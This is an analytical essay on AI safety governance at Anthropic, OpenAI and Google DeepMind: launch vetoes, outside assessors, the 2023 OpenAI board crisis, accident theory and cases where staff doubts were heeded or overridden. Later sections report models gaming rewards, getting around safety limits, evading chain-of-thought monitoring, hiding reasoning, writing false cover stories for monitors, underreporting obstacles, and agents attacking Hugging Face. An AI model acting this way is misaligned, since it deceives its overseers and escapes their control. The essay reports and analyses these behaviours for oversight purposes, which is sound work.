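Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies its safety policy. In 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, required the chief executive and the officer to decide together on deployment and to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and could take reports about the officer's own conduct to directors.

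In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version of the policy with one that no longer commits the company to pausing whenever safeguards are inadequate, so the officer who enforces it has less power to stop a launch.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors but can't halt a launch themselves. Anthropic designed the Trust so that the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the directors.

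Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, a council of Google staff must agree that the argument for its safety is adequate before general release. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads one of these councils.

In the table below, a body with a veto can prevent a launch, and a body that hears appeals takes complaints from people who disagree. The Anthropic entries describe version 2.2, and the Google entry describes the September 2025 version of its framework, 3.0.

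| Body | Advice | Veto | Appeal | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | No | OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Receives it | Yes, and makes the decision | No | Filed confidentially for a stock-market listing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | For some outside assessors | Will receive one assessor's full findings |
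| OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees the company | Yes, can reverse decisions | No formal route for staff | Three new directors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Shared with the chief executive | Yes, for breaches of the policy | New policy in February |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, on changes to the policy | No, but elects directors | No | Anthropic offered shares to the public |
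| Google DeepMind's councils | Yes | Yes, above a critical level | None described | Google's parent company was already listed |

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to let staff who manage catastrophic risks report a serious danger anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month and show reports to its directors at least every quarter, and it can't retaliate. But it can still launch a model before the directors see a report.

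### What a stock-market listing changes

After a company lists its shares, the same people can still stop a launch, but doing so may lower the share price within minutes. Employees and directors who own shares can then see how much money the decision cost them long before anyone knows whether it prevented harm.

Anthropic's Trust is vulnerable because a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, as the company explained in 2023. New investors may care less about the Trust than the founders do, but thousands of scattered shareholders would have a harder time organizing against it.

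Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been listed since 2004, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin still hold just over half the votes. Their control protects Google's managers from impatient investors, but gives DeepMind's councils no independence from Google. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

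OpenAI's plans are confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell how a stock market listing would affect the Foundation. To list, the company would eventually have to describe the Foundation's powers to investors, which could make those powers easier to check.

### The Bing test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing on users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

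Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4. After the article came out, it confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had approved the test only afterward.

One of OpenAI's directors learned about this from an employee in a hallway, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman. The director was leaving a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

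The test was small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. But an approval rule stops a launch only if the people launching the model ask for approval, and Microsoft could give users the model before the safety board knew about it.

### The five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do it, and investors had no vote.

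Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. OpenAI was also arranging a share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion, so employees could lose a lot if the company collapsed. Nearly all employees signed a letter demanding his return. By late Tuesday OpenAI had announced a deal to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. They were not trying to stop a particular launch. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who don't trust what they are told can't judge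 whether a model is safe, so both accounts can be true.

The episode shows that a legal power can be of little use when the organization depends on people who oppose using it. It is weaker evidence about a decision to delay a model, because removing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's shares and jobs, while a month's delay would have given staff much less reason to threaten to leave.

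OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release, but declined to say whether it had ever done so.

The other companies' records are just as hard to interpret. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The company's safety process changed the terms of the launch but did not stop it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published the model's safety documentation weeks later, so outsiders couldn't tell at first what Google's reviewers had seen.

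### A disputed reorganization at OpenAI

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. In a paper for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the team's job as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities" and the dangers they could create. The team could not veto a launch, but it supplied evidence to those who could.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the report said the company called this streamlining before a stock-market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

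Both sides agree that different senior people now cover different dangers, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The arrangement could help if specialists learn about problems sooner from the researchers they work beside. It could also hide dangers that span more than one specialist's area, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to get more computing power and improve itself. Jain would then have to combine warnings that might each look tolerable alone.

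Critics have also linked the reorganization to the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company's restructuring, places the reorganization right before the attack. The *Financial Times* dates it a few weeks after the attack, in which case it can't have been a cause.

### A safety researcher on the Foundation's board

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and later for the US government. At OpenAI, he helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. He can judge a technical argument about a dangerous model better than most company directors.

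California's agreement with OpenAI required the Foundation to appoint a second director who was not on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, all of the Foundation's 11 directors except Christiano and Kolter sit on both boards. To get the full board to block a launch, the two would need to persuade at least four of the other nine. The page also cites doubts that a few part-time directors can supervise OpenAI's safety work.

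Kolter's committee can act without the approval of the company's board. But its members depend on the people they oversee for most of what they know about what is happening inside the company.

Executives announced and explained the known stoppages of 2026, including the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. In August The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many projects connected with Astra and with cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". Under that rule, a dispute about safety delayed the work, but the executives who had made the rule could end it.

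### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun inviting outside assessors to work on their premises. They previously controlled much more of what outsiders could see and say. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can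 dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could protect a nervous tester, because talking to METR becomes part of the job instead of a possible leak.

METR is the only assessor with this much freedom. Anthropic's lowest tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons and needs permission to publish. Assessors in a middle tier will get less information than METR but similar rights to publish. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, assessors must be independent of the developer to qualify, for instance by owning no shares in it and taking no funding from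 it. Anthropic still chooses them and could presumably decline to invite them back.

Under the arrangement, METR published an assessment in November of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment led some people in the field to call for new rules. So METR can publish an uncomfortable finding within weeks, but nobody has reported that this delayed a launch.

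### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had run a smaller trial between July 21 and August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that stayed in the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently say what OpenAI had removed.

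In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. They include time for a company to fix problems before the assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it can also keep a warning private until after a launch.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task:

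- Apollo will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. A second, broader study of the company's monitoring is still under discussion.
- Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception are any good.

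| Assessor | Access | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed questions, models and periods, for four months | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
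| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers; interview rights unclear | Will publish some findings; terms unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of one training run | Interview rights unclear | Terms unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Own report, with redactions and nothing about models used only internally |

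According to thezvi, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports the finding, which could leave readers unable to check Apollo's conclusion.

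Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests it refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. The two have also agreed on a longer study in early 2027, which should cover how test results influence release decisions more directly than anything in the first phase.

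### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

In September Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to that. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation.

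The three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. thezvi adds that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

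A company has reason to be careful, since some of the assessors also work with its competitors. A narrow study can also be excellent, because METR can learn more from one training run it can search freely than from a guided look at ten. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and a list of approved colleagues falls well short of that. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, had offered METR more in an agreement a month earlier.

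More access would not solve every problem. METR's investigators spent only six days on site after the Hugging Face attack and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. According to Mother Jones, investigator Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

### Assessors can report but not stop

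No published term gives any of these assessors the power to halt a launch or a training run. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to stop what it is doing. Even then, the order may come too late. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

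An assessor who can only publish can still make a launch less attractive. Let $D$ be what a delay costs the company, $R$ what it would lose if an assessor published evidence that it had released a dangerous model, and $q$ the chance that the assessor finds that evidence and can publish it. A company that considers only its own interests will wait when

$$qR > D.$$

If a month's delay costs $300 million and exposure would cost $1 billion, the company waits when the probability of exposure, $q$, is above 30%. Restrictions on access and publication both lower $q$. Transluce can't publish any results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report puts no pressure on OpenAI's decisions about that model.

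Transluce can apply pressure in private, though. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and it can also take disputes over access there. This is the closest any assessor comes to being able to stop a launch. The findings also give the committee information that OpenAI's executives didn't write. But Transluce's six weeks start in early December regardless of any launch date, so OpenAI could release a model before the committee reads anything about it.

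Courts could also stop a company from outside. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". A judge can order a company to change what it does, but usually long after a launch.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Independence | Information | Stop authority | Protection | Default during a dispute |
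|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Low; leaders appoint it | Good | None | Company policy and state law | Leaders decide |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Fair; its chair is not on the company's board | Mostly from the company | Yes | Its members are directors, not staff | Launch goes ahead unless it acts |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Low; a co-founder has held the job | Good | Shared | Company policy and state law | Under version 2.2, launch waited for approval |
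| Anthropic's Trust | High | Second-hand | None directly | Shareholders can change the Trust | Launch goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Low; all insiders | Good | Yes, above a critical level | State law for some staff | Launch waits for approval above that level |
| METR at Anthropic | Fair; Anthropic chose it | Good | None | Can publish without consent | Launch goes ahead |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Mixed | Limited | None | Varies by contract | Launch goes ahead |

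The people with the best information mostly work for the executives who want to launch, while more independent people know less or can't stop a launch. The Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having both independence and power. It would get much of the information it lacks if staff could send it technical warnings directly, with a right to a written answer before release.

The default matters because most of these people have little time to act. A part-time director who hears about a problem two days before a launch has to persuade colleagues to intervene, while the company can carry on. OpenAI's September proposal would reverse this default for large training runs by requiring developers to have a safety case before continuing. The run would wait if reviewers rejected the case or couldn't agree on it.

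Requiring a safety case would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed, provided someone outside their team can reject it. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol planes, written mostly by the manufacturer and checked by an outside company. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire. Its writers had assumed the plane was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

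## How often safety concerns are overridden

Someone gave a warning before the Challenger launch, the Columbia breakup, the 737 MAX crashes and the Uber crash in Tempe. People study these cases because they ended badly, so the cases are poor evidence of how often organizations ignore warnings. When NASA launched a shuttle in July 2006 over the formal objections of its chief engineer and its head of safety, the crew returned safely and no commission investigated the decision.

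### The launches nobody investigates

Suppose a company makes 100 launches. Staff doubt 40 of them, and five end in harm.

| | Ended in harm | Went well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had doubts | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Nobody had doubts | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| All launches | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Two people can draw different conclusions from accurate facts about the same company. An investigator who studies the five harmful launches finds that the company ignored a warning before four of them (80%), and concludes that it doesn't listen. A manager who remembers all 40 launches that testers doubted knows that 36 of them (90%) went well, and concludes that testers worry too much.

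The doubts were still informative. Launches that staff doubted ended in harm 10% of the time, about six times the 1.7% rate for launches they did not doubt.

Whether a 10% risk is acceptable depends on the size of the harm. If the company had held back all 40 doubted models, it would have given up 36 good launches to avoid four bad ones. That is worthwhile when a bad launch costs more than nine times what a good one earns. If a good launch earns $100 million and a bad one causes embarrassing headlines that cost $50 million, the company should release all 40. If a bad launch causes a $9 billion disaster instead, the company should hold back all 40, because the four bad launches would lose $36 billion and the 36 good ones would earn only $3.6 billion.

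If the possible loss is $9 billion, Carlsmith's inequality puts the highest acceptable chance of harm at 100/9,100, or about 1.1%. The company should then hold back whenever testers object, even if they are wrong 98 times out of 100. Even the launches that nobody doubted would be too risky. When the possible harm is very large, a long record of false alarms is therefore a poor reason to stop listening to testers, though it may justify looking for a cheaper response than cancelling a launch, such as another week of tests.

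### Judging a decision after the disaster

Knowing how an event turned out makes the outcome seem more predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those he had told that the British won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also rated the outcome they were given as more likely.

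This hindsight bias affects how people assign blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the cost. Others read the same facts but also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them called the city negligent for not paying.

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken applied the problem to organizations in two 1988 papers. In *Executives' Perceptual Filters*, they argue that people who know an outcome was bad look for bad decisions behind it and usually find some, though the same decisions would have looked sound if things had turned out well. In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds until Something Breaks*, they try to describe the situation as NASA's staff saw it. Like Vaughan, they describe a drift in which organizations adjust a working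 system to save money or time, and learn where the limit is only by crossing it.

The engineers' recommendation against launching Challenger below 53°F and Robbie Miller's email at Uber were both recorded before the accidents, so neither is a product of hindsight. But hindsight can make one warning stand out from the many others that managers received in the same month. A fair assessment of the managers' decisions would have to include those other warnings.

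### Can organizations run dangerous technology reliably?

Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent disasters. If it can't, whether a company should use the technology at all matters more than how many warnings it heeds.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent one. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody planned for and operators can't see. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another quickly and leaves little time to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators responded sensibly to what they believed was happening,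 and their actions made things worse.

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening because the system is complex, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. He thought no organization could fully provide both, so he wanted society to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

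Around the same time, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying organizations that seemed to be doing what Perrow thought impossible. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the flight decks of Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets about a minute apart on a crowded deck full of fuel. On these decks, even the lowest-ranking sailor can suspend flight operations without asking a superior. The psychologist Karl Weick later worked with Roberts and described habits of mind that such crews share, including constant attention to small failures and a willingness to let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

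In this research, the leaders of reliable organizations put safety above output. The organizations have backups for people and equipment, give authority to people close to the work, and constantly train and learn from mistakes. But the Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records, and Perrow built his theory largely on accidents, so their samples were biased in opposite directions.

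Scott Sagan tried to settle the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal looked like the high-reliability researchers' strongest example, because the military had spent heavily on safety and had never started a nuclear war by accident. Sagan expected the history to support them, but he found a long series of close calls.

On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had miswired the alarm, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

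Backups also created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so its crew could check whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 it crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. If the crash had destroyed the radar, it could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to play down such incidents, so the organization learned less from them than it should have.

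Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed any organization could be perfectly safe, and that the two theories were less opposed than Sagan had suggested. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's side can always cite the near misses, while La Porte's can cite the fact that no war happened. Perrow's theory also explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow didn't consider Challenger a normal accident, because a single part failed in a way that engineers had warned about.

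### Which conditions AI companies meet

AI companies easily meet Perrow's condition of complexity, since nobody can list in advance how a new model will behave with a new tool. Coupling varies. GPT-4o was loosely coupled compared with a reactor, since OpenAI could take about a day to restore the old version. Coupling is tighter for models that strangers have downloaded, which nobody can recall, and for AI agents, which can do a lot of damage in minutes. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This loosens the coupling, but only if someone notices the problem and gives the command.

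The conditions for high reliability are harder to meet. OpenAI does have backups, with several layers of protection around its models, from isolated research environments to live monitoring. But layers help most when they fail independently, and all of these have to contain the same increasingly capable model. In August, OpenAI announced that it would expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought. The next month it released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes as better at avoiding monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is better still at evading it in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

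AI companies do look for small failures. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Company leaders say that safety comes first, and have sometimes accepted delays for it. But ordinary employees cannot halt a launch. The companies are weakest on practice, because their staff get a new model every few months, whereas aircraft carrier crews repeat the same landing thousands of times with planes they know well.

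A former OpenAI safety employee has called the company's safety culture broken and wants Silicon Valley to rely on experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware. These experts could teach AI staff a lot about reporting faults and shutting systems down, but AI companies would still lack the decades of experience with a fairly stable technology that those fields have.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is closer to the Berkeley researchers than to Perrow. In the second part of his pacing essay, he writes that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the idea that it is fixed, like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that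 careless developers are more dangerous than careful ones, but Perrow asks whether careful ones are safe enough, and the good intentions of the people in charge don't answer that question.

### GPT-2 and the cost of looking foolish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text convincingly for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

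Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Two young researchers from Brown University built and published their own copy of the full model that August, so withholding it did not keep the technology from the public for long. When OpenAI released the last version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The fear of GPT-2 looks quaint only in hindsight, now that people run far stronger models on their own laptops. In February 2019 nobody knew how much damage a machine that wrote fluent text would do, and waiting nine months did little harm. The absence of misuse is also weak evidence that the doubt was wrong, because a delay gives others time to prepare.

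### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, called Meena and later LaMDA, well before ChatGPT came out. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that two of its builders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to let the public try it. Executives refused, partly because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbots and later faced lawsuits from families who said the bots had harmed their children.

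In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a small startup because it had more of a reputation to lose. Two months later they announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

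Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. That April, Bloomberg reported on the weeks before the launch, using internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Staff who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". One found that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Another asked colleagues on an internal message board not to launch it, in a post that nearly 7,000 people saw.

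According to the *New York Times*, two Google reviewers recommended against releasing Bard, and the director of their group changed their assessment before it went higher up. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether it should go ahead. Senior managers then approved a limited launch with warnings to users.

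Bard made plenty of mistakes, but there is no well-documented case of it causing the injuries the tester feared. Google could reasonably say that the launch worked out, though the testers could reply that dangerous diving advice is still dangerous even if nobody is known to have followed it. The main change between the refusal and the launch was the competition. LaMDA had improved by then, but staff who tested Bard still found much the same kinds of fault.

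### Mythos Preview and Muse

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made the more expensive decision not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first gave selected organizations access so they could repair their own systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was probably referring to this model in April when it described one of the latest models as too powerful for its maker to release.

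Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders can't verify the size of that loss, but the four-month hold was much longer than most others on record, and Anthropic had a finished model to sell.

Meta has also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September 2026 while implying that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. He had a reason to show that Meta could be careful on its own, so his statement is weak evidence of how serious the concerns were.

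### What companies did about documented doubts

The table below lists these cases and others in which someone inside an AI company doubted a model or how the company was testing it. Some of the doubts came from executives rather than staff.

| Case | Doubt | Decision | Outcome | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Misuse for fake news and spam | Staged release over nine months | No strong evidence of misuse by the end | Company's own statements |
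| Google's LaMDA, before 2023 | Safety and fairness | Hold | Two builders left and launched a rival | Press report; fairly detailed |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Testers and reviewers found it unready | Release | Many errors, no documented injury | Press reports with internal documents; Google disputes parts |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Too little time for safety tests | Release | No known catastrophe | Unnamed staff; company partly agrees |
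| GPT-4o update, 2025 | It felt slightly off | Release | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Company's own detailed account |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | More tests needed | Delay of some weeks | Release in August | Chief executive's statement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking ability | Limited release | Some lost lead, by Anthropic's account | Company's own statements |
| OpenAI's tests of new models, 2026 | Two employees called the monitoring too weak | Tests continued | Attack on Hugging Face; link unproven | Press report based partly on messages |
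| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security | Delay | Unclear | Chief executive's statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Didn't reliably stay within its authorization | Hold | New version seven weeks later | Company and press |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Safeguards not yet good enough | Training delayed to January | Not yet known | Essay and legal filing |

The companies held back or delayed in seven of the 11 cases and went ahead in four. So companies don't always override staff doubts, and they can postpone a release or give up some revenue for safety. The table isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

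Companies may be more likely to hold back a model when their executives are worried about it. In most of the seven cases where a company held back a release, the known doubt belonged to the executives themselves. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest exception, because OpenAI delayed it over concerns "voiced by its researchers", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. In all four cases where the company went ahead, the doubts came from employees without the power to decide. Executives can act on doubts they share, so part of this pattern is unavoidable. But it suggests that public statements by worried executives are weak evidence of what happens when only a tester is worried.

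The outcomes are also a poor guide to how often doubters are right. Trouble followed at least two of the four decisions to go ahead, a far higher rate than the 10% in the example of 100 launches. But OpenAI wrote its account of the GPT-4o update because the update had failed, and the warnings about monitoring became news after the attack on Hugging Face. Neither decision would probably be in the table if it had gone well.

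A company can also stop withholding models before it has resolved the concern that led it to do so. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to its safety report. GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with an older model, but the result gives reason to doubt that OpenAI fully solved the problem.

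### The warnings of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios published the broadest account so far of staff doubts about unreleased models, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). In it, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely.

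The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Reinforcement learning had made the models better at cheating to get high scores, including by getting around safety limits. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

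Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. They were predicting a decision the executives had not yet made, so the article documents staff doubts but no new case of a company overriding them. The two dozen sources are a small share of the companies' thousands of employees, though a lot for a news story, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article doesn't give a number for "many".

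Neither company denied that staff were worried. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Its first point is a good objection to the proposal to keep models internal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released, and a company that uses a dangerous model for its own research has already deployed it in Carlsmith's sense.

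Politicians reacted within hours. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) notes that the letter did not yet ask for a slowdown, and that neither company had said it would stop releasing models.

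On November 30, Anthropic disclosed the delay to its next training run, and Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also postponed some product launches (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*). It will hold some newer models back from general release until it has better filters against misuse, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

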